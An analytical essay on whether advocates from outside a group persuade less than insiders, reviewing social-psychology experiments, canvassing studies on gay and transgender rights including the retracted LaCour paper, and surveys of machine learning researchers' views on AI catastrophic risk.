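The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. The 1982 study compared two topics, abortion and the death penalty, which differed in much besides the direction of public opinion. The later study used one topic, homosexuality, and compared people who had different perceptions of where public opinion was heading. If the Zeitgeist works by making listeners feel that a view is gaining ground, those who notice the trend should be easier to persuade, but the later study did not find this. A changing society could still help a minority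 in ways that listeners do not notice, for example by making its arguments more familiar.

The lack of a correlation is also weak evidence if most participants had the same impression of where opinion was heading. Suppose persuasion has a correlation of 0.3 with perceptions of the Zeitgeist across the whole population. A researcher would need about 85 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If perceptions vary only half as much among students on one campus, the correlation falls to about 0.16, and the researcher needs about 320. An experimenter could avoid this problem by telling some participants that support for gay rights was growing and others that it was shrinking, then giving both groups the same speech.

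## Outside dissenters and what listeners say in private

In Clark and Maass's experiments on homosexuality, straight advocates had more influence than gay ones. If people resist outsiders mainly because they worry about what their peers will think, the outsiders' disadvantage should shrink or disappear when people can give their opinions privately. Psychologists tested this several times in the 1980s and got conflicting results.

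### Pupils answering by ballot

The results most favourable to outsiders come from British schools. In *Minority influence and social categorization*, Martin (1988) repeated an earlier comparison of in-group and out-group minorities. The in-group minority had more influence on public answers, but the out-group minority had at least as much influence on private ones.

In this series of experiments, described by Mugny and Pérez, Martin asked fourteen- and fifteen-year-old pupils in Britain how large a grant should go to those who chose to stay in school past sixteen. A few weeks later, each pupil read a text that proposed nearly twice the amount they had named. Martin told them that less than 10 percent of the population supported the proposal. The pupils then named an amount again, in public or by ballot.

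Two of the experiments also had control groups, who gave a second answer without reading the text. In public, pupils who read the in-group minority's text raised their figures more than the controls did, so the insiders had persuaded them, and pupils recoiling from the outsiders did not explain the whole gap between insiders and outsiders. In private, pupils generally moved further than in public, and the insiders' advantage disappeared.

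The outsiders were slightly ahead in private, but their lead was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that outsiders do better there. It is also hard to show that they do equally well. The first experiment had 68 pupils, or 17 in each of the four conditions if Martin divided them evenly. Even if the two texts had moved those pupils by the same average amount, the true difference could plausibly have been as large as about 0.7 standard deviations in either direction. A researcher would need about 430 pupils for each speaker to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a difference larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

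The topic may also have helped the outsiders, because agreeing with them about the grant could benefit listeners in a way that agreeing about abortion would not. Some of these pupils would soon be eligible for the grant, so they had a reason to support a larger one whoever proposed it, provided their friends did not find out whose proposal they were backing.

### Abortion, where insiders won in private

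Clark and Maass's second 1988 paper, *The role of social categorization and perceived source credibility in minority influence*, reports nearly the opposite result. Participants received arguments from a majority and a minority at the same time. When the minority belonged to their own group, participants moved towards the majority in public and towards the minority in private, a pattern Moscovici called conversion. Out-group minorities who argued for abortion had no effect on private answers, and those who argued against it made participants more favourable to abortion.

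Clark and Maass's participants also heard from a majority, whereas Martin's pupils knew that few people supported the larger grant but heard nobody argue against it. A listener who hears both sides and distrusts the outsiders can adopt the majority's position instead. Clark and Maass also used a different topic, abortion. Many people's views on abortion are part of how they see themselves, which gives them a reason to avoid siding with outsiders even when nobody else will know.

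The movement towards abortion looks like a backlash against the outsiders, but the majority, which argued for abortion in that condition, could also have caused it. If so, it is odd that a majority arguing against abortion did not move people the other way. Perhaps the participants already leaned towards allowing abortion and were easier to push in that direction. Testing a group that heard only from the majority would help to settle this. Butera and colleagues describe a few studies in which people moved away from the position of a minority that argued rigidly and seemed dogmatic.

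Participants found the in-group minority more credible than the out-group minority, and those who found a minority more credible moved further towards it. Yet the in-group minority still had more influence after Clark and Maass controlled for credibility. This counts against the idea that listeners discount outsiders only because they seem biased or badly informed.

How strongly it counts is uncertain, because controlling for credibility ratings can remove too little of the gap or too much. It removes too little if the ratings are imprecise, as with ratings of self-interest. To see how it can remove too much, suppose insiders move listeners 6 points and outsiders 2, for reasons unrelated to credibility, and listeners then rate whoever persuaded them as more credible. Controlling for the ratings would shrink the 4-point gap even though credibility caused none of it.

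### How an outsider could change minds after being rejected

Mugny and Pérez think that listeners respond to a minority in two ways. They first compare themselves with the speaker. Agreeing openly would identify them with someone their own group disapproves of, which is harder when the speaker is an outsider, so they refuse. If the minority keeps to its position, the conflict continues, and listeners may then try to work out the principle behind that position. Mugny and Pérez call this validation, and listeners can do it without approving of the position.

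A listener who recognises the principle behind a minority's argument can apply it to other issues. In experiments in Spain, where abortion was illegal at the time, young people read a text in favour of free, legal abortion and answered questions about both abortion and contraception. A reader who rejects the text might still notice that it rests on a general case for personal freedom, and become more tolerant of contraception. Because the text takes no position on contraception, this reader can change without visibly joining the minority.

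Some experiments support parts of this account. In a 1985 study that Butera and colleagues describe, people discussed abortion either with three opponents or as a group of three facing one opponent. They later listened to a recording and reported what they had thought and felt. As the discussion went on, the negative reactions of those facing a lone opponent focused increasingly on the arguments, while the negative reactions of those facing three focused more on the people. In the study of a proposed final exam, the minority had more indirect influence when students listed both good and bad possible consequences of meeting it than when they listed only one kind.

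On this account, an outsider can even have an advantage. Listeners can settle a disagreement with an insider by going along, without thinking much about the issue. Going along with an outsider is harder, so the disagreement continues and they have more reason to think about it. Mugny and Pérez cite three experiments in which outsiders did better on an indirect or delayed measure:

- Secondary school pupils who liked hard rock learned that 80 percent of pupils preferred new wave music, either at schools like their own or at less prestigious vocational schools. Both messages had the same effect on liking for new wave. The vocational pupils had more effect on liking for contemporary music, which resembles new wave.
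- In the experiment with coloured checks, people followed their own sex more on colour, but the opposite sex had more effect on their preferences about how many elements a figure contained.
- Citizens read a text in favour of foreigners' rights, supposedly by a minority of fellow citizens or by a minority of foreigners. The citizens had more influence at first. Two weeks later, readers of the foreigners' text had moved further towards it, but only if it used humanitarian arguments and not political ones.

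None of these is a clean test of a double minority. In the first two, the message came from most members of the other group, and the issue was a matter of taste. In the third, the delayed shift doesn't show that the foreigners ended up persuading readers more than the citizens did. If the citizens moved readers 6 points at once and the effect lasted, while the foreigners moved them 2 points at first and 3 more later, only the foreigners would show a delayed effect, but their total effect would still be a point smaller.

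The delay also has two possible explanations, as Mugny and Pérez acknowledge. Readers may have needed time to think, or they may have remembered the argument and forgotten who made it. A researcher could test this by reminding half the readers who wrote the text before asking their opinion again. If the reminder cancelled the shift, forgetting would be the better explanation, and an advocate whose group is constantly in the news could not count on a delayed shift.

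### Whether conversion requires a shared identity

Pérez and Mugny subtitled a 1987 paper "When being an outgroup is an advantage". In 1996 David and Turner turned this into a question in their own subtitle, and answered that being an outgroup was not an advantage. Turner's theory, as Wood (2000) summarises it in *Attitude Change*, is that disagreement with people we see as similar makes us uncertain and gives us a reason to resolve it. If so, a minority should convert only listeners who share an identity with it.

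David and Turner's out-group minorities drove listeners further away even in private and after a delay, which is a serious problem for the view that outsiders need only privacy or time. But the groups in those experiments were closely tied to the attitudes in dispute, so a listener who accepted the out-group's argument would have gone some way towards leaving their own group. Martin's pupils, by contrast, could accept another school's figure for the grant and stay loyal to their own. Outsiders may therefore do better in private when the issue has little to do with what separates the groups.

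Another experiment suggests that listeners privately consider a minority's view only if they see a real chance that it is right. In a 1984 study, Mugny had people judge the lengths of lines. Butera and colleagues report that a minority normally affected a latent measure but not direct answers. When the experimenters first explained that the task involved optical illusions, the minority affected neither, presumably because people assumed it was mistaken. Group membership could have the same effect, because a listener who attributes the disagreement to the speaker's group may stop thinking about it.

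The 1987 experiment is hard to use as evidence for either side. Alvaro and Crano describe it as a study of 165 Spanish schoolgirls aged 15 to 18, who read an argument for legal abortion from a minority of women or of men. The girls then saw that either women or men opposed five of its claims. Alvaro and Crano report that the women had more influence than the men on attitudes to contraception, and that the men had little influence on either issue. This insider advantage on the indirect measure is hard to reconcile with the 1987 paper's subtitle. They also say that influence on abortion was greater when either the source or the opposition was male, which fits poorly with their statement that the men had little influence.

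Even a clear advantage for the men could have had two explanations. Men were outsiders to these girls, but they also had less to gain personally from legal abortion, so readers had less reason to suspect them of self-interest.

### Change on an issue nobody mentioned

Alvaro and Crano think insiders might have more indirect influence because people give fellow group members a lenient hearing. Listeners don't attack an insider's argument or insult the person making it, as long as the argument doesn't threaten the group's existence. In return, everyone understands that the insider will not get the change they want. But because listeners take in the argument without much resistance, it can still affect their related attitudes.

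Alvaro and Crano tested this in a 1997 experiment. Students read an argument against allowing gay people to serve in the military, attributed either to a minority of fellow students or to an out-group minority. The argument did not change their views on gay soldiers. But those who thought it came from fellow students became less supportive of gun control, which the text never mentioned. Alvaro and Crano had found in preliminary research that students' attitudes to the two issues were linked, although the students did not realise it.

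The result contradicts the idea that outsiders are better at producing indirect change. It also raises a difficulty for Mugny and Pérez's explanation, because readers who did not know the two issues were linked are unlikely to have changed their view on one by working out a principle behind the other. But the two kinds of indirect influence could have different causes. Listeners might connect abortion and contraception through deliberate thought, and gun control and military service through associations they don't notice.

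Alvaro and Crano make an exception for questions with a correct answer. On matters of opinion, listeners expect outsiders to disagree and can ignore them. On a factual question, they may value a check from someone who doesn't share their group's biases. Outsiders should therefore stress that a question is factual, not a matter of taste or values. This is a prediction of Alvaro and Crano's model that the experiment about gay soldiers did not test.

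Wood and colleagues' 1994 meta-analysis of 97 experiments found that minorities had about as much influence in public as in private. Majorities had more influence than minorities on direct answers in both settings, but the two did not differ on indirect answers. If fear of other people's reactions were the main obstacle, privacy should have helped minorities more than it did.

Martin could still be right, because the public and private averages combine different kinds of minority. Suppose insiders move listeners 6 points in public and 4 in private, while outsiders move them 2 in public and 4 in private. With equal numbers of each, the average is 4 points in both settings, even though outsiders move listeners twice as far in private. The averages are evidence against the idea that privacy helps unpopular views in general, but they don't show whether it removes a penalty for the speaker's identity.

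Wood notes that minorities often have no measurable effect, even on indirect measures. An advocate who has not changed an audience's view on one issue therefore cannot assume that its views on another are changing.

### When listeners expect the outsider to disagree

In small working groups, people may accept disagreement more easily from an outsider than from an insider, as the 2003 studies in *The effects of categorically based expectations on minority influence* found. Phillips and Loyd (2006), in *When surface and deep-level diversity collide*, explain that people expect those who resemble them to share their opinions, even on subjects unrelated to the resemblance, so they are more surprised and irritated when a similar person disagrees.

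In related 2004 research, Phillips and other colleagues gave one member of a group information that the others lacked. Groups discussed it more thoroughly and performed better when that person was a stranger or came from a different social group. When the informed person was one of several people who knew each other, the others had to make sense of an unexpected disagreement as well as do the task.

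Phillips and Loyd then studied insiders who disagree. They asked 112 first-year business students to imagine working on a business plan in a group of three, where the other two favoured a different market. Some imagined working with two other business students, and others with one business student and one medical student. A second study used real groups and divided people by location. Across the two studies, dissenters found mixed groups more accepting and argued more persistently and confidently in them, even though the outsider sided with the majority.

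This can be reconciled with Alvaro and Crano's expectation that listeners are lenient towards insiders, because being irritated with a speaker is different from resisting the argument. Phillips and Loyd also note that people pay more attention to information from those who resemble them. A listener could be annoyed with a colleague for disagreeing and still think harder about the colleague's reasons than about a stranger's.

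These groups also had a shared task, unlike the audience for a political speech. The outsiders were medical students or people from another location, and the business students had little reason to dislike them. Much of the research measured feelings, discussion and group performance, which can all improve without anyone adopting the dissenter's view. The 2003 paper says only that outsiders "may" have more influence in mixed groups.

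In one of the experiments in *No guts, no glory* (2006), a minority's in-group or out-group status had negligible effects on persuasion. Harassment by other people mattered more, and harassed minorities were more persuasive on several measures. Speaking up despite harassment may have suggested courage or conviction, which an outsider can show as easily as an insider.

### What to measure before saying an outsider failed

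A researcher first needs a control group that hears no speech. Suppose a scandal in the news lowers support for a policy by 3 points in the control group, while support stays level among people who hear an outsider defend the policy. The speech kept support 3 points higher than it would otherwise have been, but without the control group it would seem to have had no effect.

The researcher should also ask for public and private answers, and at least some listeners should give only a private one. People who have just rejected an outsider in front of others may repeat that answer in private to stay consistent. Martin avoided this by asking separate groups, but that design can't show whether the same person refused openly and agreed privately. Mugny and Pérez prefer to ask each person both ways because they think the open refusal can help bring about the later change. A large study could do both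 by assigning some people to answer twice and others to answer only in private.

Pupils who vote by secret ballot may still be thinking about their classmates. In a 1987 experiment that Wood describes, women who had been told to think about two older relatives later said they did not much like a sexually explicit text, although the relatives would never know. Wood also cites evidence that people who expect to account for their answers sometimes think more carefully, so a public answer may be more than a distorted version of a private one. If an outsider is less persuasive in public than in private, listeners may be protecting their reputation, or they may have looked harder at the argument and found it weak. Giving some listeners a strong argument and others a weak one would help to separate these explanations, because careful listeners should penalise only the weak one.

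To measure indirect influence, the researcher should choose a related issue beforehand and check, with people outside the study, that attitudes to it are linked to attitudes on the issue the speaker argues about, as Alvaro and Crano did. Otherwise it is too easy to search a long questionnaire for any attitude that changed. A second round of questions some weeks later would show whether an outsider's influence grew or an insider's faded.

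Each extra measure makes a false positive more likely. Suppose insiders and outsiders are equally persuasive, and a researcher compares them on four independent measures (public, private, indirect and delayed). At the usual 5 percent threshold, there is about a 19 percent chance of at least one false difference, and about a 10 percent chance of a false advantage for the outsider. Real measures overlap, which lowers these figures somewhat, but a researcher who finds an outsider advantage on one measure out of four should still repeat the experiment with that measure named in advance.

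Which measure matters most depends on the speaker's goal. If a speaker needs colleagues to sign an open letter, their private agreement is not enough. A campaigner before a secret vote needs to change people's private answers, and a shift on a related issue helps little unless it eventually changes their views on the ballot question.

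## Gay and transgender canvassers talking to voters

In the 1988 laboratory experiments, gay advocates persuaded straight students less than straight advocates did. Campaigns for gay and transgender rights face a similar problem when they choose canvassers, the volunteers and staff who talk to voters door to door. Several campaigns have let political scientists study their work, which provides some evidence about what happens when real advocates talk to voters outside the laboratory.

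### The study that Science retracted

The most famous result, which favoured gay advocates, was untrue. LaCour and Green (2014), in *When contact changes minds*, reported in *Science* that 22 gay and 19 straight canvassers had tried to persuade 972 voters to support same-sex marriage. Both groups supposedly had large effects at first, but only the gay canvassers' effects lasted to the final survey nine months later. Their influence also supposedly spread to other people in the voters' households. If the result had been true, double minorities would have had a large advantage over single minorities.

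Two other political scientists, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, admired the paper and planned to extend it. When they launched a pilot study in May 2015, far fewer people answered their survey than LaCour and Green had reported. They contacted the survey firm they believed had done the original work. The firm had never heard of the project, had never employed the person they asked for, and said it could not have done much of what the paper described.

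Broockman and Kalla re-examined the published data and asked Peter Aronow, a political scientist at Yale, to check their analysis. *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015) listed eight problems. Several concerned a "feeling thermometer", a question that asks people to rate their feelings towards a group from 0 to 100. People answer it inconsistently, but in one of the original paper's two studies, respondents' first ratings accounted for over 90 percent of the variation in their second. Real respondents also tend to choose round numbers such as 50, but this pattern appeared only in the first round of data.

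The first round also matched a national survey from 2012 almost exactly, although LaCour and Green had supposedly recruited their voters in Los Angeles County. The share of people below any given point on the scale differed by at most 0.9 percentage points between the two datasets. When Broockman and colleagues kept only the Californians in the national survey, the largest gap rose to 6 percentage points. They concluded that someone could reproduce the anomalies almost exactly by taking a random sample from the national survey and adding noise to simulate the later rounds.

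Green asked Science to retract the paper, and the journal did so on 28 May 2015. *Editorial retraction* (McNutt, 2015) gave two reasons, both confirmed by LaCour's attorney: LaCour had not paid respondents as the paper claimed, and the paper's statement about who funded the research was false. LaCour had also failed to produce the original survey data, and he did not agree to the retraction. According to PBS's *Face-to-face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says*, he denied the accusations but said he couldn't prove his case because the original data no longer existed.

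So neither the paper nor its retraction is evidence of whether gay advocates have an advantage or a handicap. In an interview for *Fighting Transphobia in 10 Minutes* (Chipman 2016), Broockman objected to claims that the hypothesis had been disproven and called it "just unproven".

Even genuine data from this design would have been hard to interpret. *When Contact Changes Minds* (LaCour, 2015), an entry in a public registry of experiments, describes straight canvassers telling the story of a gay friend or relative. A gay canvasser could tell their own story, which may be more moving regardless of whom the listener identifies with.

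### Ten minutes on a doorstep in Miami

In December 2014 the Miami-Dade County Commission banned discrimination against transgender people in housing, employment and public accommodations. Two organisations that campaign for lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender (LGBT) people, the Los Angeles LGBT Center and SAVE in South Florida, feared a backlash and sent canvassers to talk to voters. Broockman and Kalla went ahead with the study they had been planning and measured the effect of the canvassing in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016).

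Broockman and Kalla first invited 68,378 registered voters to take an online survey, and 1,825 completed it. They randomly assigned 913 of these people to a conversation about transgender people and 912 to one about recycling, with members of the same household always assigned the same topic. The recycling conversations solved a common problem in canvassing research: people who open the door to strangers may differ from people who don't. Because canvassers knocked on everyone's door, Broockman and Kalla could compare the two groups using only the 501 people who answered.

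The canvassers who discussed the transgender topic introduced themselves as volunteers from SAVE. They told voters that they might have to vote on repealing the new law, asked for their views, and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. They then explained what "transgender" meant, and canvassers who were transgender said so at this point. Each canvasser next asked the voter to describe a time when other people had judged them negatively for being different, and encouraged the voter to use that memory to imagine what transgender people experience. At the end, voters said whether the exercise had changed their minds. The conversations lasted about 10 minutes on average.

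The follow-up surveys came by email after three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months. They contained dozens of unrelated questions and did not mention the canvassing. Voters who had talked about transgender people rated them about 10 points more warmly on the feeling thermometer than those who had talked about recycling. For comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The treated voters remained more accepting in every survey, including the one at three months, which 385 people completed.

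The conversations also increased support for the law, though less clearly. The first two surveys showed no difference between the groups. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group did not know what "transgender" meant, so they added a definition from the third survey on, as they had preregistered. Treated voters were then 0.36 points more supportive than the recycling group on a scale from –3 to +3. They remained more supportive after everyone watched an advertisement attacking such laws, and the difference was 0.30 points at three months.

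### How well the study compares the canvassers

Of the 56 canvassers, 15 were transgender and 41 were not. Broockman and Kalla randomly assigned geographic clusters of voters to one group of canvassers or the other. Both groups increased acceptance. Broockman told Chipman that their best guess was a small difference between the two groups, "but not much".

Even if transgender and non-transgender canvassers each had a clear effect, the difference between their effects is very uncertain, as a rough calculation shows. On the combined measure of acceptance, the overall effect was about four times its standard error. If the thermometer ratings were equally precise, the 10-point effect had a standard error of about 2.5 points. Suppose also that transgender canvassers, who made up 27 percent of the total, met 27 percent of the voters. The standard error of the difference would then be about 5.6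 points, and the 95 percent margin about plus or minus 11 points. So even if both groups had appeared to shift voters by exactly 10 points, the true gap between them could have been as large as the whole effect.

The result does make a severe handicap unlikely. With so few voters, the transgender canvassers' estimated effect had to be 8 or 9 points to be statistically significant on its own, and it was significant. That would have been very unlikely if most voters had rejected them. Two commenters on *Gay persuasion update* (2016), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, judged the difference from the graph by eye. One thought it was within one standard error, and the other thought the transgender canvassers had done better.

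The calculation may still be optimistic, because it treats every conversation as a separate test, although the study had only 15 transgender canvassers. If two or three of them were exceptionally persuasive, their results could hide a penalty for the rest. Experience may also matter a great deal. In a comment on Gelman's post, Broockman gave a "noisy estimate" that experienced canvassers were about two and a half times as effective as first-timers. Random assignment made the voters who met each kind of canvasser similar, but it could not make the canvassers equally experienced.

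The other 41 canvassers may also have seemed like outsiders to some voters. They represented SAVE, an LGBT organisation, and some may have been gay or lesbian. A conservative voter could have seen all of SAVE's canvassers as part of the same out-group. If so, the transgender canvassers might have done as well as the others because voters penalised both groups, and comparing the two would not reveal that penalty.

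### Race, gender and age

Later canvassing studies test a different kind of identity more precisely. *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) pooled eight experiments with 6,139 observations. Six involved canvassers talking about transgender people, undocumented immigrants or abortion, and the other two involved video calls between Democrats and Republicans. In each experiment, who talked to whom was random or nearly random, so the paper could test whether people changed their minds more when the other person shared their race, gender or age.

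In the canvassing studies, a conversation shifted attitudes by about 0.10 standard deviations on average. The shift was only 0.007 standard deviations larger when the voter and canvasser were of the same race, with a standard error of 0.028. Sharing a gender also showed no advantage, and that estimate was about as precise. Before seeing the results, 80 percent of the academics and campaigners the researchers surveyed had expected canvassers to be more effective with voters of their own race.

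In the studies that had records of failed visits, Broockman and colleagues found no significant difference in how readily voters opened the door to canvassers who looked like them and to those who didn't. Such a difference would have changed who ended up in each group.

The estimates rule out a benefit large enough to justify the cost of matching canvassers to voters, but they don't rule out a large handicap for outsiders. For race, the best estimate of the difference is close to zero, but the confidence interval extends to about 0.06 standard deviations. If the true difference were at that upper limit and half the conversations were matched, insiders would shift attitudes by 0.13 standard deviations and outsiders by 0.07, just over half as much.

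A more important limitation is that race, gender and age often had nothing to do with the topic. A Black canvasser and a white canvasser who both ask a voter to support undocumented immigrants may seem to have equally little personal stake, and neither has to belong to the group they defend, whereas a transgender canvasser who defends transgender people belongs to that group. The pooled studies therefore show that ordinary demographic differences are no great obstacle to persuasion in conversation, but they provide much less evidence about a double minority whose identity is itself the subject of the disagreement.

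### Callers who came out, and messages from insiders

The political scientists Brian Harrison and Melissa Michelson reached a conclusion closer to the laboratory result. They responded to the retraction in a 2015 article for Good Authority that described 15 of their own experiments on same-sex marriage. In one set of fundraising calls for an LGBT rights organisation, callers who identified themselves as gay or lesbian were less successful than callers who were straight or did not come out.

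This could be an identity penalty, but it differs from the double handicap because the calls went to people in Iowa who already supported the organisation. The gay callers were therefore out-group speakers with a majority view in that audience. Also, the outcome was a donation, and someone can be fully persuaded by a cause and still refuse to give it money.

The two sets of callers may also have differed in skill or manner. Straight volunteers could not use the script in which the caller came out, and some gay volunteers did not want to. A better design would use only gay callers willing to come out, with each call randomly assigned to include that disclosure or not. This would compare the same people saying slightly different things.

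Most of the other experiments compared messages from different sources. The table gives the four for which Harrison and Michelson report numbers.

| Audience | Source in the listener's group | Comparison source | Gain in support for same-sex marriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious people | A reverend | A citizen | 11 percentage points |
| Fans of the Green Bay Packers football team | Former Packers player LeRoy Butler | The entertainer Jay-Z | 14 points |
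| American football fans | Ravens player Brendan Ayanbadejo | An anonymous source | Over 10 points |
| Black residents of the Atlanta area | Black callers who mentioned President Obama's support | Callers who were not Black | About 13 points |

The Packers experiment is the most convincing, because Butler's message made no difference to people who were not fans. If Butler had persuaded fans because he was more likeable than Jay-Z or better known in Wisconsin, non-fans should have responded too. The other experiments are less convincing because a reverend has moral authority with religious people as well as a shared identity, and a named athlete may be more persuasive than an anonymous source even to people who dislike the Ravens.

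The Atlanta calls come closest to testing a double minority. The callers who were not Black were outsiders, and only about 28 percent of the people they spoke to said they supported same-sex marriage, so the campaign's view was unpopular. But the Black callers' script also cited Obama, so the 13-point gap combines the effects of the caller's race and an endorsement from a popular Black president. Respondents also gave their answers directly to the callers, so some may have told a Black caller what they thought the caller wanted to hear without changing their opinion.

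Harrison and Michelson acknowledge that they measured attitudes only during a single call or meeting, and that gay canvassers might still be better at producing lasting change. Their results therefore conflict less with those from Miami than they first appear to. A voter who hangs up on a gay fundraiser is refusing that person directly, whereas the Miami voters answered a university's questions online, days or months later. British pupils in the 1980s also penalised outsiders more in public than by secret ballot, but the canvassing and fundraising studies differ in too many other ways to confirm that privacy explains their different results.

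Another explanation comes from theories that people judge arguments when they think hard, but rely on shortcuts, such as whether the speaker is one of their own, when they are paying little attention. A football fan reading one sentence from a player probably uses the shortcut, whereas someone answering questions on a doorstep has to think. Broockman and colleagues suggest this as a reason why matching made so little difference, but their experiments didn't measure how hard people were thinking. The theory also doesn't easily explain the laboratory results, since straight minorities were more persuasive than gay ones even when students discussed the issue with them face to face.

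### What changes between the laboratory and the doorstep

The confederates in the 1980s experiments argued for a position, while the Miami canvassers spent much of their time asking questions, and voters drew part of the argument from their own memories. Even a voter who suspected the canvasser of self-interest had no reason to discount their own experience of unfair treatment. Broockman told Chipman that what matters is the work canvassers "get the voter to do". An out-group speaker might therefore lose less influence by asking questions than by making a speech, although none of these studies randomly assigned gay or transgender advocates to one or the other.

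Fear for their reputation should also have mattered less to voters than to students in the laboratory groups, because the students had peers listening and voters at their own front doors usually did not.

A transgender canvasser's identity could also help on this topic. The main outcome in Miami was how voters felt about transgender people, and a voter who liked the canvasser had some reason to give a warmer rating even if nothing the canvasser said had persuaded them. This could have offset a loss of persuasiveness. A speaker from an unpopular group who argues about something else would not get this help. Support for the discrimination law is a better measure of persuasion, but the published comparison of transgender and other canvassers uses the tolerance scale.

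Fewer than 3 percent of the voters invited completed the first survey, and only about a quarter of those later answered the door. People willing to do both may be more open to strangers than most. Broockman also mentioned a similar study on abortion that found no effect, so the method doesn't work on every issue.

It is also unclear whether the canvassers held a minority view among the people they met. Scientific American reports that these Miami neighbourhoods had supported an earlier ballot measure against LGBT rights, which suggests a hostile audience. But local politicians had just passed the law that the canvassers were defending, and opinion was moving quickly in favour of LGBT rights. A transgender canvasser may have differed from some voters in both view and identity, and from others only in identity.

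The conversations worked on voters who had begun less supportive than average, who were the most likely to find the canvassers' view unwelcome. To test whether differing from these voters in identity as well as view made canvassers less persuasive, Broockman and Kalla would have had to compare the two kinds of canvasser among those voters alone. If those voters made up half the sample, the margin of error on that comparison would grow from about 11 points to about 16.

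## Machine learning researchers judging warnings from inside and outside their field

The canvassers in Miami knew that some voters would dislike the law they were defending. Advocates who warn machine learning researchers about an AI catastrophe are less clearly at odds with their audience, because the share of researchers who agree with them depends on how strong a claim they make.

### How many researchers share the concern

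Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These figures total 120 percent, so at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both statements if everyone answered both questions. The two views are compatible, since a researcher may think that colleagues should take a 2 percent risk seriously and also that anyone who puts it at 50 percent is exaggerating.

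Other surveys asked about stronger claims. In 2023, Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts contacted about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The 2,778 who responded answered questions about human extinction in several wordings. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) covers researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with language. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked a broader group in summer 2024 to write down the one thing that worried them most. In November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported the newest survey, which asked about slowing AI development. The table lists the claims roughly from mildest to strongest.

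| Claim | Result | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77 percent agree | 111 AI experts |
| Developers should slow or stop work on frontier AI | More than half agree | AI researchers, reported November 2026 |
| AI has at least a 5 percent chance of causing extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | About half put it that high | 1,321 published AI researchers, 2023 |
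| AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century on the level of all-out nuclear war | 36 percent agree | NLP researchers, 2022 |
| Existential risk is my greatest worry about AI | 3 percent | 3,718 AI researchers, 2024 |

An advocate who says only that the field should take catastrophic risk seriously holds the majority view, so they cannot be a double minority whatever group they belong to. Rationalists and effective altruists usually go further. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median among the researchers in 2023 was 5 percent. The researchers' mean was 16.2 percent, because some gave very large figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a much higher average, 50.5 percent, among people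 who came to a public event on the subject at Harvard.

According to Field, roughly 40 percent of respondents to the AI Impacts survey put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent. An advocate who tells a room of machine learning researchers that the risk is 25 percent is therefore probably stating a minority view, though not a very rare one.

Experts who agree that AI could cause a "catastrophe" may also disagree about extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They gave 18 of them more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. But an outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than $100 billion in losses or more than a million deaths. An expert could think such losses are likely and still consider warnings about human extinction science fiction. Support for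 slowing frontier AI is similarly hard to interpret, because a researcher might want this to protect jobs or limit the power of a few companies.

### Why 3 percent and 5 percent can both be right

Critics of AI risk advocates can cite the 3 percent who named existential risk as their greatest worry, while the advocates can cite the median estimate of 5 percent for its probability. The two results are compatible because one question was about priorities and the other about probability. A researcher who thinks AI is certain to spread misinformation and has a 5 percent chance of ending humanity could reasonably name misinformation as their greatest worry.

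The 3 percent also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified safety fears (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0). Together with the 3.4 percent for existential risk, these add up to 12 percent, but the true total is probably lower because an answer could go into up to three categories. So most researchers were more worried about something else, most often deliberate misuse. Eighty-seven percent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

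Each survey has critics who doubt that its respondents are typical. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the AI Impacts survey because he thought many questions assumed the perspective of an "AI-doomer". If many sceptics did the same, the survey would overstate concern.

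AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to think that self-selection had little effect. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and nearly everyone who began the survey finished it. Respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, so the figure was not produced by people already worried about AI. Sceptics may still have stayed away. But if a tenth of the non-respondents declined because they thought the risk was zero, and the rest resembled the people who answered, the true median would be about the 45th percentile of the published answers, which is unlikely to be far from 5 percent.

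AI Impacts in turn criticises the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues for a response rate of 4 percent, although O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent. Both figures are correct, because 7.6 percent of the 99,516 people invited started the survey, but only 4.3 percent ended up in the final data. The AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 15 percent.

Both surveys predate much recent AI progress. AI Impacts has since released results from 2024 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". More researchers may now agree with an advocate than the older numbers suggest.

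### Twenty-eight researchers rate eight introductions

A pilot study from 2022 suggests that machine learning researchers prefer warnings from other machine learning researchers. Vael Gates and colleagues chose authors at random from three leading conferences, and about 28 of them read or watched eight introductions to AI safety. They rated each one on seven-point scales for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

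Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, came first on all three measures. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, and Ajeya Cotra received the lowest overall ratings. Both worked at Open Philanthropy, the funder with close ties to effective altruism. Some researchers commented that they wanted to hear from people who worked in AI.

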